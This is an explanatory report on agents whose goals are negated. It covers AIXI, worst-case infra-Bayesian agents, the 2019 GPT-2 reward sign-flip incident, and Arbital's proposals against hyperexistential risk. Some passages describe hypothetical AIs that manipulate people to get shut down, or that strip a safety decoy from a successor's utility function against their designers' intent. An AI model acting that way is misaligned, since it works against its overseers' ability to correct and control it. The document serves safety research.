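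AIXI doesn't become equally confident about actions it never takes. In one example, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence against the belief that jumping would be fatal. It comes to expect that it will live forever, but not that it would survive any action it could take.

The minus sign can therefore affect an agent's beliefs indirectly. In the perilous environment, suppose Emmy and her inverse both start out 90 per cent sure that action 2 is as dangerous as described, with a 10 per cent chance that it is harmless. Emmy always takes action 1, so she stays 90 per cent sure. Her inverse takes action 2. If it survives, its odds that the action is dangerous fall from 9:1 to 9:2, then to 9:4 after a second survival and 9:8 after a third.

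At that point the inverse stops trying action 2. One more attempt, followed by action 1 for good, is worth −1.5 times the chance of surviving the attempt. This beats the −1 it gets from playing safe only if that chance is below 2/3, and the inverse now puts it at about 74 per cent. So if action 2 is dangerous, there is a 1 in 8 chance that the inverse survives three attempts and then plays safe for good, as Emmy does. The inversion changed only the utility function, so the two agents started with the same beliefs. They now disagree about the danger because they took different risks.

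### Death or ignorance

The missing probability may have nothing to do with death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match the agent's chance of dying. *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, an informal essay on the same research, argues that neither missing probability nor death implies the other.

First, a program can stop producing percepts when nothing is threatening the agent. This is most likely after a history that is simple to describe. The destruction of the agent's machine may be such a point, but so are many harmless ones, perhaps the thousandth identical percept in a row. Second, AIXI can expect its machine to be destroyed without expecting its percepts to stop. Because AIXI isn't part of the world it models, it might predict a dark screen and controls that no longer do anything. The value of being destroyed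 would then depend on the rewards AIXI expected to receive with the dark screen, which needn't be zero.

An embedded agent such as Emmy can represent death without relying on a gap in its predictions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts, as parts of one universe. If Emmy's utility function covers whole worlds, it can assign any value to a future after her death. For example, she could want a forest to outlive her, and her inverse would then want the forest gone, including during the time after the inverse itself has died. Only an agent whose utility is the sum of the rewards it receives while alive has to value the future after its death at zero.

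Wyeth and Hutter propose reading the missing probability as ignorance instead. A program that stops producing output has then failed to predict what comes next, but the world continues. The missing probability could belong to any continuation of the history, so the agent's beliefs correspond to a set of probability distributions. The agent needs a rule for choosing actions given this set, and they study one that assumes the worst continuation.

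If all rewards are at least 0 and 0 is among them, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros, which is worth the same as death, so the two readings agree. They differ if rewards can be negative, because some continuations are then worth less than zero. They also differ in the perilous environment, where the lowest possible reward is 1. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the risky plan is worth more there if the missing probability represents ignorance than if it represents death, since the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step.

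| | Safe plan | Risky plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, gap means death | 1 | 2/3 | safe |
| Inverted agent, gap means death | −1 | −2/3 | risky |
| Original agent, gap means ignorance | 1 | 4/3 | risky |
| Inverted agent, gap means ignorance | −1 | −2 | safe |

Both agents' choices depend on which reading is right. If the gap means ignorance, it offers the inverted agent no escape through death, and the agent instead faces a possible −2 at every step.

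A third possibility, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, is to divide the missing probability among the programs that do make predictions, in proportion to what they predict. The risky plan is then worth 2 to the original agent and −2 to the inverse, so each chooses as it does under ignorance. Under either alternative, every history goes on forever, so subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every plan's value by the same amount and again doesn't affect which plan the agent chooses.

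Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory. They also note that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth's summary of the research, calls the work an early conference paper without complete proofs and says any application to safety would come much later.

### Approaching a value from above or below

Negating the rewards also changes what a program can find out about a plan's value. No program can compute AIXI's values exactly, but if rewards are never negative and the gap means death, a program can run all the hypotheses side by side and add each reward they produce, suitably weighted, to a running total. The total never falls, and it approaches the plan's true value from below. The program can't tell how close the total is, since a slow hypothesis may still produce more reward.

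If someone negates the rewards, the same running total never rises. Wyeth and Hutter note that the value can then be approached from above, but typically not from below. Suppose the total for one of Emmy's plans has reached 0.6, so she knows the plan is worth at least that much. Her inverse knows only that the plan is worth at most −0.6 to it, and more computing may lower that bound. By this method, Emmy can confirm that a plan is good enough but can't rule one out, and the reverse is true of her inverse.

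This asymmetry also depends on reading the gap as death. If the gap means ignorance and the agent assumes the worst, a program can start from the lowest possible total reward and raise its estimate whenever a hypothesis predicts something better, so it approaches the value from below whether rewards are positive or negative. Wyeth and Hutter's result has little practical benefit so far. It doesn't directly improve the existing method for approximating AIXI, which needs only estimates that eventually converge, from either side.

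### The same zero in ordinary learning programs

Many practical learning programs do reach an end, after which their reward is implicitly zero. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found this problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert. In the methods they studied, a second program tries to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and the learner earns reward for fooling it. Once the task ends, the learner gets zero, often because nobody thought to specify anything else.

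One common formula for these rewards can never be negative. It suits tasks where the aim is to stay upright or alive, but when the aim is to finish quickly, the learner can get more reward by delaying. In an example from the paper, the expert reaches the goal in two steps. Copying the expert yields about 0.77, while going back once and repeating the first step yields about 1.06. Another common formula gives only negative rewards, and learners that use it tend to end the task early. To remedy this, Kostrikov and colleagues also learned a reward for the state after the end, instead of leaving it at zero.

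*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of diagnostic tasks for such programs, includes a matching pair based on this example. In both tasks, the learner can move between two states until time runs out, or end the task early. Every reward is 1 in the first task and −1 in the second, and this change of sign changes the right answer from staying to leaving. A program that is biased towards leaving will do well on the second task without having learned anything from the expert, but its low score on the first will reveal the bias.

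### Death-seeking as a safety device

Martin and colleagues suggested using the zero value of death as a tripwire, a mechanism meant to stop an AI before it becomes dangerous. An agent that wants to keep receiving rewards has a reason to resist being switched off. If its rewards were all negative, it would have a reason to switch itself off, and might do so once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. Other proposed tripwires need an explicit condition that the AI must not violate, and a sufficiently intelligent AI might find a way around it. This agent would not want to get around its tripwire. Martin and colleagues called the proposal tentative and warned that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. Giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a serious design problem.

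For this purpose, subtracting a constant from the rewards is better than negating them. In the slot machine example, both changes make Emmy want to quit. If she can't, she still chooses machine A when 1 is subtracted from the rewards, but she chooses B when they are negated. An agent with lowered rewards would therefore keep doing its job until it found a way out.

Martin and colleagues' result about survival suggests a weakness in this plan. An agent that tried to end itself several times and failed would become more confident that those methods don't work. If it concluded that no method would work, it would act like an ordinary reward seeker again, despite the lowered rewards.

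*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) develops a similar idea for AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. In one example, the shutdown button is in a safe that the AI could open on its own only by cracking codes. People offer it access to the safe in return for useful work. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, which reveals that it had become dangerous.

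The best-known objection is that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by behaving as badly as it could. Goldstein and Robinson reply that its designers could make bad behaviour an ineffective way to get shut down, for example by cutting its computing power so that it kept running but could do very little. They argue that a mistake in the design would usually be safe, because the AI would end up switched off and the designers could try again. That is plausible for an AI that produces disturbing pictures until somebody switches it off, but less reassuring if the AI can do serious damage first. They acknowledge that it must not come to think that the best way to destroy itself is to kill many people as well.

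They also mention a danger that depends on what the AI counts as itself. If it included all its copies and similar versions, it might try to destroy the whole world to make sure none of them was left running.

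## An agent that plans for the worst case

Suppose Emmy can have 0.5 units of utility for certain, or open a sealed box that contains something worth between 0 and 1. She knows nothing else about the box, so she has no probabilities for calculating its expected utility. She could choose by comparing the worst outcome of each option. The box could be worth 0, so she would take the certain 0.5.

If someone negates her utilities, the sure option is worth −0.5 and the box is worth between −1 and 0. The worst the box could bring is now −1, so she takes the sure option again, even though her goal has been reversed. To reverse her choice, someone would also have to make her compare best cases instead of worst cases. (This example and the later calculations about Emmy are original.)

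| Utilities | Case she compares | Sure option | Box | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | worst | 0.5 | 0 | sure option |
| Negated | worst | −0.5 | −1 | sure option |
| Original | best | 0.5 | 1 | box |
| Negated | best | −0.5 | 0 | box |

The values in the last row are the negatives of those in the first. This is true in general, because the best case of −u is minus the worst case of u. So the exact opposite of an agent that maximises its worst case is an agent with negated utilities that maximises its best case.

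In the earlier square-root example, negating the utility function reversed the dislike of gambles because that dislike came from the function's shape. Emmy's caution about the box comes from her decision rule, which negation doesn't change.

### When a cautious agent and its inverse agree

Emmy's rule also works when she knows some probabilities but not others. Her beliefs are then a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and she values each option at

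V(a) = the lowest expected utility of option a over all the distributions in the set

If the set contains only one distribution, Emmy maximizes ordinary expected utility, and negating her utility function reverses her ranking. Otherwise, the effect depends on how the options' ranges overlap. Suppose one plan will save between 40 and 60 per cent of a forest, and another will save between 10 and 90 per cent. Emmy prefers the first plan because it saves at least 40 per cent. Her inverse also prefers it, because it saves at most 60 per cent. Whenever one range lies strictly inside the other, both agents choose the narrower one. If the second plan would save between 50 and 90 per cent instead, neither range would contain the other, and Emmy would choose the second plan while her inverse would choose the first.

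So a cautious agent and its inverse can sometimes agree, even though they are zero-sum opponents with the same beliefs. If the 10-to-90 plan is already under way, both will accept a switch to the 40-to-60 plan. The values they place on an uncertain plan needn't add up to zero. Emmy values the 10-to-90 plan at 10 and her inverse values it at −90, because each has a different worst case.

Agents that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions can't agree in this way. Emmy violates the independence condition. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if a hidden ball is red, another pays 1 if it is black, and she has no idea which colour it is. Each ticket is worth 0 to her. But if she tosses a fair coin to decide which ticket to take, she has an even chance of winning whatever the colour, so the toss is worth 0.5. Independence would require her to be indifferent between the toss and a ticket. Reversing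 her preferences would give an agent that prefers either ticket to the toss, which no cautious agent does.

### An opponent called Murphy

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making based on the worst-case rule. It is for agents whose hypotheses don't include a full description of their world. An ordinary Bayesian agent, which has a single probability distribution, has few guarantees of learning well in this situation, but an embedded agent such as Emmy can hardly avoid it. Kosoy told Filan (2021) in an interview that an agent can't have a perfect model of itself, because trying to build one leads to a kind of infinite loop.

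An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent sees a 0 or a 1 each day. The digits on even days follow a learnable pattern, but the agent knows nothing about those on odd days. A Bayesian agent might treat the odd days as fair coin tosses. If ones come up only a third of the time, this mistake can stop it from learning the pattern on even days. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a hypothesis about the even days that allows any distribution on the odd ones.

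In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan asked Kosoy what the agent would lose by averaging over all these distributions. She answered that averaging would make it an ordinary Bayesian again. If the agent keeps the whole set and the set contains the true distribution, it can expect at least as much utility as in the worst case it planned for. Negating the utility function turns this lower bound into an upper bound. With the first forest plan, Emmy can expect at least 40 per cent of the forest to survive, so her inverse can expect at most 60 per cent to be lost.

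The worst-case rule is like a game against an imaginary adversary, nicknamed Murphy, who chooses the worst distribution for the agent. The agent's hypotheses are about the laws that Murphy has to obey. The agent learns these laws by noticing that some things go better than Murphy would like. For example, if the chair in the agent's room stays in one piece, some law presumably stops Murphy from breaking it.

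Murphy also helps explain why the inverted Emmy refuses the box. He minimises the utility of whoever is playing against him, so when Emmy's goal changes from having trees to getting rid of them, he switches from burning trees to planting them. This is the descriptive reading of "the agent's utility". On the fixed reading, Murphy would keep minimising Emmy's old utility function, which would help the inverted Emmy. She would then open the box, just as if she had switched to comparing best cases.

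Assuming the worst is sensible when most random changes do harm, as they would to a human body or a city. But some situations are already so bad that random changes tend to improve them. Meteorites would make a minefield safer by setting off some of the mines, and someone who gets every answer wrong on a test with five options per question would do better by guessing. A healthy forest is a similar situation for the inverted Emmy. Most accidents there kill trees, which is what she wants, yet she plans for the outcome in which the most trees grow.

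One proposed remedy is a Murphy who always pulls utility towards the level of a thoroughly random world, whether that makes things worse or better. This Murphy chooses the same distribution for a utility function and its negative, so every option's value changes sign and the ranking reverses. If a random world has utility 0, for example, the box is worth 0 to both Emmy and her inverse. Emmy takes the sure 0.5, and her inverse opens the box to avoid −0.5. But the choice then depends on where zero is set, so someone has to work out what a random world is worth.

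### Which programs the universe runs

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel extended their theory to agents that don't treat themselves as special, and called the result infra-Bayesian physicalism. A Cartesian agent such as AIXI describes the world in terms of its own actions and observations. Actions and observations don't appear in the laws of physics, so the agent's hypotheses need extra rules to translate particles and fields into observations such as camera pixels.

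These rules make some absurd hypotheses look reasonable. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera. "Every pixel is black" is a very short description in the agent's own terms, so supposing that the laws of physics change whenever this happens adds little complexity to the agent's hypothesis. But in physical terms, a law with an exception for one camera would be extremely complicated.

A physicalist agent starts with hypotheses about the whole universe and then looks for itself inside it. Each hypothesis describes how the physical universe might be, across all of space and time, and what every program would output. The agent hasn't worked out all of mathematics, so it can be as unsure about a program's output as about tomorrow's weather. Physical facts can also be linked to program outputs. If a calculator is working out 7 × 9, what appears on its screen depends on the answer.

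Kosoy and Appel use such links to infer which programs the universe runs, a procedure they call the bridge transform. For a program that outputs either 0 or 1, the procedure compares how likely each state of the physical world is under each output. If the two distributions don't overlap, the universe must be running the program, and if they are identical, there is no evidence that it is. Suppose a lamp has a 0.9 chance of being on if the output is 0, and a 0.3 chance if the output is 1. The two distributions share a probability of 0.3 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", an overlap of 0.4, so the program is running with a probability of at least 0.6.

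The agent finds itself in the world by applying this test to its own source code. If the physical world would differ depending on which hand its program raised on seeing a red room, then the universe contains the agent seeing a red room.

The agent's utility depends on which programs run and what they output. (Kosoy and Appel write about losses, which are utilities with a minus sign. This doesn't change any choices, because they also replace the lowest expected utility with the highest expected loss.) Such an agent can care about things it never observes, such as a stranger's suffering. But it doesn't distinguish a forest from a complete simulation of one, and extra copies of a program don't change its utility. Kosoy defends ignoring copies by asking whether a computer that performs every step twice to catch errors is running one program or two, and she sees no clear place to draw the line.

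"Me" also has a different meaning in this theory, because a selfish physicalist agent wants the universe to run its own source code with pleasant inputs. Emmy and her exact copy Cora have the same source code, so they would share this goal instead of competing. But an agent's goal is part of its program, so negating Emmy's goal changes her source code. Someone would still have to decide whether "my program" refers to the old version or the new one.

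### Goals that can only favour more programs

The original theory restricts what a physicalist agent can want. If each program has the same output in both of two worlds, and the second world runs everything the first one runs and perhaps more, the monotonicity principle requires the agent to like the second world at least as much as the first. As Kosoy told Filan, the agent can't hold that "this program is a bad program which I don't want to run".

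The reason is that the bridge transform can show that a program is running, but not that it isn't. A description of the world in terms of tennis balls leaves out the bacteria on them, and a description of the bacteria leaves out their atoms. However detailed the agent's description is, there may be a finer level at which the universe runs more programs. This is why the probability in the lamp example was at least 0.6, not exactly 0.6. The agent assumes the worst about whatever it doesn't know. If it dislikes a program, the worst case is that the program is already running at some level the agent can't see, and nothing the agent does will change that.

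Someone could still give the agent a goal that violates the principle. But Kosoy and Appel proved that, with beliefs of this kind, the worst-case value of any goal is the same as that of a replacement goal that obeys the principle. If we hold every program's output fixed and ignore programs that run only partially, the replacement is

U*(S) = the lowest value of U(T) over every set of programs T that contains all of S

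Suppose Emmy assigns 1 to worlds that run a certain forest program and 0 to worlds that don't. This goal satisfies the principle. The inverted Emmy assigns −1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't, which violates the principle. The replacement goal assigns −1 in both cases, because the forest may be running even if the inverted Emmy sees no trace of it. She is therefore indifferent to whether the forest exists and has no reason to destroy it.

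The same thing happens to every permitted goal that favours some programs running. Its negation favours fewer programs running, so the worst case is always that all of them are already running. Only goals that don't depend on which programs run avoid this. If an agent cares only about what programs would output, both its goal and the negation satisfy the principle.

If a goal includes both likes and dislikes, only the likes remain. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to a child getting an ice cream and −100 to a person being tortured, and both events are programs that the universe might run.

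| What runs | Goal | Replacement | Negated goal | Its replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −100 | 0 | −1 |
| Ice cream only | 1 | −99 | −1 | −1 |
| Torture only | −100 | −100 | 100 | 99 |
| Both | −99 | −99 | 99 | 99 |

The original agent acts as if the torture made no difference, and its inverse acts as if the ice cream made none. If the child gets an ice cream only when the torture goes ahead, both agents will choose the torture. Their goals are exact opposites, but each acts as if no event had negative value, so neither has a reason to prevent what the other wants.

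For a selfish agent, the principle implies that death is the worst possible outcome and that having extra copies with different experiences can never be bad. Kosoy and Appel therefore let the agent's best-off copy determine its utility, which restricts how that utility can be inverted. Suppose Emmy has two copies with rewards of 3 and 1, so she values the world at 3. Negating each copy's reward gives −3 and −1, so she values the world at −1, which is allowed. Negating her value for the whole world instead gives −3, which isn't allowed because adding a copy with an original reward of 4 would lower her utility to −4. Even under the permitted inverse, death remains the worst outcome, whereas an inverted reward seeker would prefer death to any other outcome if all its rewards were negative.

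### Where the principle comes from

Kosoy and Appel found the principle odd, since people can easily imagine a world that is worse than nothing. They suggested four possible explanations, starting with the one they thought most plausible. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, in which case describing them would require a theory of Cartesian agents in a physical universe. The mathematics may contain a mistake. People who would rather die than suffer may not be certain that death is the end, so their preference may partly reflect their beliefs. Finally, the principle may be right, in which case we should accept its consequences.

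A critic on the forum LessWrong argues that the problem comes from infra-Bayesianism itself, and that physicalism only makes it more obvious. The argument also assumes that the badness of torturing exact copies of a person in exactly the same way grows more slowly than the number of copies. Many people find this plausible, and Kosoy accepts the stronger claim that extra copies make no difference.

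An agent that assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed will suppose that the insides of quarks are full of torture, including a vast number of copies of any torture it might cause. One more would then hardly matter. For example, if n copies of a torture have a utility of −100√n, the first lowers utility by 100, but the 10,001st lowers it by only about 0.5. An ice cream worth 1 would more than make up for that. The agent doesn't assume that there are hidden ice creams too, because they would make the world better. An ordinary Bayesian has no reason to expect more hidden tortures than hidden ice creams, so it can still prefer to avoid the torture.

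Kosoy replies that infra-Bayesianism leads to the principle only if the agent cannot rule out that any given computation is running somewhere. Her physicalism makes this assumption because it gives hypotheses good mathematical properties when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. She suspects these properties matter for learning but doesn't know whether they are necessary.

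The sealed box supports her reply. The inverted Emmy, choosing between −0.5 and a possible −1, took the smaller loss. So worst-case planning doesn't always make an agent ignore bad outcomes, but it does when the agent can't rule out that they have already happened out of its sight. The critic is still right about the asymmetry. An agent that knows equally little about hidden tortures and hidden ice creams has no reason, apart from the worst-case rule, to assume that there are many of one and none of the other.

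They also disagree about how much harm the principle would do in practice. Kosoy and Appel considered an AI that learns a person's goals and pursues them under the principle. They expected it to do nearly what the person wanted in most cases, because creating something bad usually means giving up the chance to create something good. They expected trouble mainly if the AI had to choose between destroying everything and a future that was even worse. The critic strongly rejects this reasoning and doesn't want anyone to build a powerful AI on such assumptions. Kosoy says she isn't proposing that anyone do so yet, and presents the theory as a direction for research.

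### Removing the requirement

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) presents new definitions, based on Kosoy's mathematics, that remove the monotonicity requirement. They replace the original bridge transform, which Ogren calls liberal, with a conservative one. The liberal transform never rules out that a program is running. The conservative transform treats a program as not running unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must be. In the lamp example, this changes the program's probability of running from "at least 0.6" to exactly 0.6.

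Hypotheses still have to meet two conditions. The actual outputs of programs must be among those the physical world allows. A hypothesis also can't assign high confidence to a program's output unless the universe runs that program. For example, it can't include the fact that 7 × 9 is 63 if nothing in the universe ever calculates this or depends on the answer. Ogren proved that the conservative transform can produce every hypothesis that meets these conditions, including some in which particular programs definitely aren't running.

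A physicalist agent can therefore want a program not to run. If the inverted Emmy believes that cutting down the forest will stop the forest program, she now has a reason to cut it down. The agent that cares about ice cream and torture can act on its actual goal instead of the replacement. A selfish agent with several copies no longer has to judge the world by the best-off copy.

So the new theory permits the negation of any goal. But the agent still plans for the worst case, so negating its goal may not reverse its choices. The inverted Emmy would still choose the plan that saves between 40 and 60 per cent of the forest over the one that saves between 10 and 90 per cent. Reversing all her preferences would also require making her plan for the best case.

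The new transform lacks a useful property of the old one, which is that learning more about the world can rule out possibilities but never add any. Ogren gives a counterexample in which a program outputs either 1 or 2 and there is only one possible physical state. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running. If the agent becomes certain that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program is running, which was previously ruled out. The liberal transform avoids this because it always leaves open the possibility that the program is running.

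This link between knowing a program's output and running the program matters most to an agent that wants the program not to run. According to Ogren, such an agent would estimate the output roughly instead of computing it exactly. The inverted Emmy, for example, might want to know how the forest would grow if she left it alone. She could find out with a complete simulation, but that would also run the program she wants to prevent.

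Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still reflects something true about learning, even though the new definitions no longer impose it on goals. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't become confident that it isn't. The original Emmy can therefore find out that she has what she wants. Even after cutting down every tree, her inverse can't be sure that the forest isn't running somewhere else, much as the agent that wants a button never to be pushed can't be sure of success on any particular day.

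Ogren considers the lack of a connection to learning theory the biggest remaining gap. Filling it would mean proving limits on how much a physicalist agent loses by not knowing from the start which universe it is in. Ogren also proposes looking for reasonable requirements that only one bridge transform can meet. If the liberal transform met them, the inverted Emmy would be indifferent to the forest. If the conservative transform did, she could want the forest gone.

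## A flipped sign in a real training run, and designs meant to survive one

In 2019, OpenAI trained a language model with the wrong sign on its reward, and nobody noticed until the training had finished. The model was a version of GPT‑2, which continues a given text, and the researchers were trying to make its continuations more cheerful. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) and OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), explain the method and describe the error.

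GPT‑2 received a short excerpt from a book and generated the next 24 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Labellers compared four continuations at a time and chose the most positive and happy one. Their choices trained a second program, the reward model, to score continuations, and training adjusted GPT‑2 over two million attempts so that its continuations scored higher.

### Negating the reward or the whole objective

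A model that cared only about the score would drift into incoherent text. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let ρ(y) be the probability that the original model writes continuation y, and π(y) the probability that the new model writes it. Training then maximises

J(π) = expected reward − β · KL(π, ρ)

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/ρ(y)) over the continuations that the new model writes. It is zero if the two models are the same, and it grows as the new model favours text that the original would rarely have written. The number β sets the price of drifting. The best possible model has

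π(y) proportional to ρ(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward for continuation y. It starts from the original probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that depends on the reward.

The table shows the effect of a minus sign in two places, for a model that can write only four continuations, with β = 1. The example and the later calculations in this section are original to this report. The original model writes the gibberish about once in a million attempts.

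| Continuation | Reward | Original model | Normal training | Reward negated | Whole objective negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Nasty | −1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0.000001 | about 0 | about 0 | 1 |

Normal training multiplies the cheerful continuation's probability by e (about 2.7) and divides the nasty one's by the same number. It then rescales the results to add up to one. Negating the reward swaps the two factors, so the nasty continuation becomes the most common. The gibberish stays rare because the penalty still applies.

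Negating the whole objective turns the penalty into a bonus for drifting from the original model. The bonus is largest when the model always writes something the original would almost never write. Always writing the nasty continuation scores 1 + log 5, or about 2.6, but always writing the gibberish scores log 1,000,000, or about 13.8.

The real model could produce far more gibberish strings, because GPT‑2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If the original model gave each token in a random 24-token string a probability of 1 in 50,257, writing that string would earn a bonus of about 260β. The reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's text, so even with β at 0.03, the lowest fixed value in the paper, the bonus would equal nearly 8 standard deviations of reward.

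So negating the whole training objective favours gibberish, while negating only the reward produces the model that most people would call the opposite. The two differ because J includes a penalty that depends on how the model spreads its probability over all continuations, so J isn't the expected utility of a continuation. In the example, normal training ends with a mixture worth 0.55, although always writing the cheerful continuation is worth only 0.31. An agent that maximised expected utility would never strictly prefer a mixture to every option in it. Cautious Emmy did prefer one when she tossed a coin between two tickets, and negating her utilities didn't reverse all her preferences either.

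### What the model learned overnight

Reorganising the code introduced the error. According to OpenAI, reversing the reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The model kept writing natural language but optimised for negative sentiment.

This makes sense if the first reversal applied to the whole objective, including the penalty, and the second restored the penalty's original sign. If the reward and the penalty had each changed sign once, the model would have earned a bonus for drifting and written gibberish. Neither account shows the faulty code, but the result fits only if the penalty changed sign an even number of times.

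With the sign flipped, GPT‑2 soon wrote only sexually explicit text, rather than sad text, however innocent the excerpt it had to continue. OpenAI called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, even cheerful ones. The reward model therefore combined happiness and offensiveness in a single score, and explicit text scored lowest.

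The penalty didn't prevent this because it limits how far a model drifts, whatever the direction. In their main sentiment experiments, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to keep the divergence near 10. If a model writes only one kind of text but keeps the original proportions within that kind, its divergence is log(1/q), where q is how often the original model wrote that kind of text. At a divergence of 10, q is about 1 in 22,000. If the faulty run used the same target, the model could switch entirely to explicit text even if the original wrote it only about once in 22,000 samples.

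The researchers were asleep during the run. They suggested giving labellers something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker stop the production line. This would help if labellers see the model's output during training, as they did in some of the experiments. Without a cord, labellers can only keep rejecting explicit text, which trains the reward model to score it even lower, and the flipped sign turns that lower score into a higher reward. Pulling a cord doesn't go through the reward, so this sign error couldn't reverse its effect.

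### One sign away from the worst outcome

GPT‑2 could do little harm with its new goal. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on a website about AI alignment and mathematics, considers the same error in a much more powerful AI. It defines a hyperexistential risk as one whose outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Suppose designers gave such an AI a function V that exactly captured humanity's values. The result of maximising V would be wonderful, but a single flipped sign would make the AI maximise −V instead.

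Many other mistakes could also kill everyone, but the article argues that designers may be able to do more to guard against this one. They can't keep a powerful AI's design far from every disastrous one, because anything able to save the world could destroy it after a fairly simple change. For ordinary disasters, people have to prevent the errors, as they do with a calculator that could in principle answer −34 to 17 + 17. But an AI is unlikely to produce a fate worse than death by accident, because it would have to single out the few outcomes that are that bad, and most simple goals would lead it merely to kill us and use the materials for something else. Designers may therefore be able to avoid every design that is one simple error away from producing such a fate.

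A correct V also creates a danger when no sign flips. An extortionist can look up the outcome that V ranks lowest and threaten to bring it about. Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and the worst outcome −1,000, and that the extortionist has a 0.1 chance of carrying out his threat if the AI refuses his demand. If he threatens extinction, refusing is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, so an AI that gives in to threats would give up at most 10 units of value. If he threatens the worst outcome, refusing is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, which is worse than extinction, so the AI would accept extinction to avoid the threat.

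### A decoy

One apparent remedy is to add a term W to the AI's utility function V, giving U = V + W. W makes the existence of a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code on it the worst possible event. If a cosmic ray flips the sign of U, the AI fills the universe with these papers, which is no worse for people than filling it with paperclips. Likewise, extortionists would threaten to produce the papers.

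For this to work, W has to penalise every extra sheet. If it penalised only the first one, the inverted AI could write a single sheet and spend the rest of its resources on minimising V.

Arbital rejects the remedy because U isn't reflectively consistent. The AI would realise that the only reason anyone has to make the papers is that its own utility function singles them out. It could prevent them from being made by removing W from its successor's utility function.

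Suppose the sign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, and a universe full of papers is worth −10,000 under W and 0 under V, the same as extinction. The AI has to choose whether its successor keeps the decoy.

| Successor | Expected value by V | Expected value by U |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the decoy | 99.9 | 89.9 |
| Doesn't keep it | 98.9 | 98.9 |

The designers care about V and want the successor to keep the decoy, but the AI cares about U and wants to remove it. Changing the numbers doesn't help, because the decoy attracts an inverted AI only if U ranks the papers below the worst outcome for people. That same ranking also gives the AI its reason to prefer a successor that would bring about the worst outcome for people instead.

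As a repair, the article suggests that W could penalise some event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway in the history of the universe. The AI then has a reason to keep W, because a successor without it wouldn't try to prevent the event. The penalty has to be large enough to attract an inverted AI but not so large that a normal one neglects V.

In the example, keeping the decoy loses 9 by U, so the repair works only if a successor that keeps W can gain more than 9 by preventing natural events. That is a lot when a good future is worth 100. If the chance of a flip were one in a million, the loss would be only 0.009. So the repair is most reliable when a flip is already very unlikely.

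In online discussions of the idea, one reader raised a different problem. The error might reverse V and leave W alone, so that the AI would maximise −V + W. It would then avoid the decoy event while making things as bad as possible for people. The OpenAI error similarly reversed one part of an objective and left another part working.

Another design multiplies U by a second term instead of adding one. Let U run from 0 to 1, and let X be 1 if a certain lamp is on and −1 if it is off. An AI that maximises X·U turns the lamp on and creates the best world it can, and one that minimises X·U also creates the best world it can, but with the lamp off. A minus sign in front of U alone does no harm either, because X·(−U) equals −(X·U). But if the AI learned U from labels that someone had reversed, it might give the best world 0 and the worst world 1. It would then create the worst world, with the lamp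 on.

### Leaving out fates worse than death

The article's preferred solution is that early AIs should never contain a full description of human values, especially the parts that identify outcomes worse than death. Such an AI would do particular tasks for its operators and avoid all large effects on the world except those they had approved. It would therefore avoid terrible effects without needing to know which were the worst. Flipping the sign of its utility function, even after removing part of the function, wouldn't make it pursue any outcome worse than paperclips.

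By the same reasoning, designers shouldn't tell an early AI to learn everything that humans value, because anything that identifies the highest values of V also identifies the lowest. Learning from labelled examples may be safer, if people give death and everything worse the same label, "bad". In the example, extinction and the worst outcome would both be worth 0. An inverted AI would have no reason to choose the worst outcome over extinction, and an extortionist would gain nothing by threatening the worst outcome. The article warns that some simple error might still lead the AI to the true V.

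A commenter on the article points out a drawback of this indifference. If the AI had to choose between extinction and something worse, it wouldn't care which it got. Nor would it help a severely ill person who begs to die. The commenter also thinks the proposal has the same problem as the decoy, because the designers' reasons for leaving these outcomes out are the same kind that lead an AI to rewrite its utility function. How much this matters depends on how often such choices come up. An AI that confines itself to approved tasks should face few of them, but an AI with general control over the future would face many, including gambles. For example, it would value an even chance of a good future or the worst outcome at 50, and so prefer that gamble to a certain 40.

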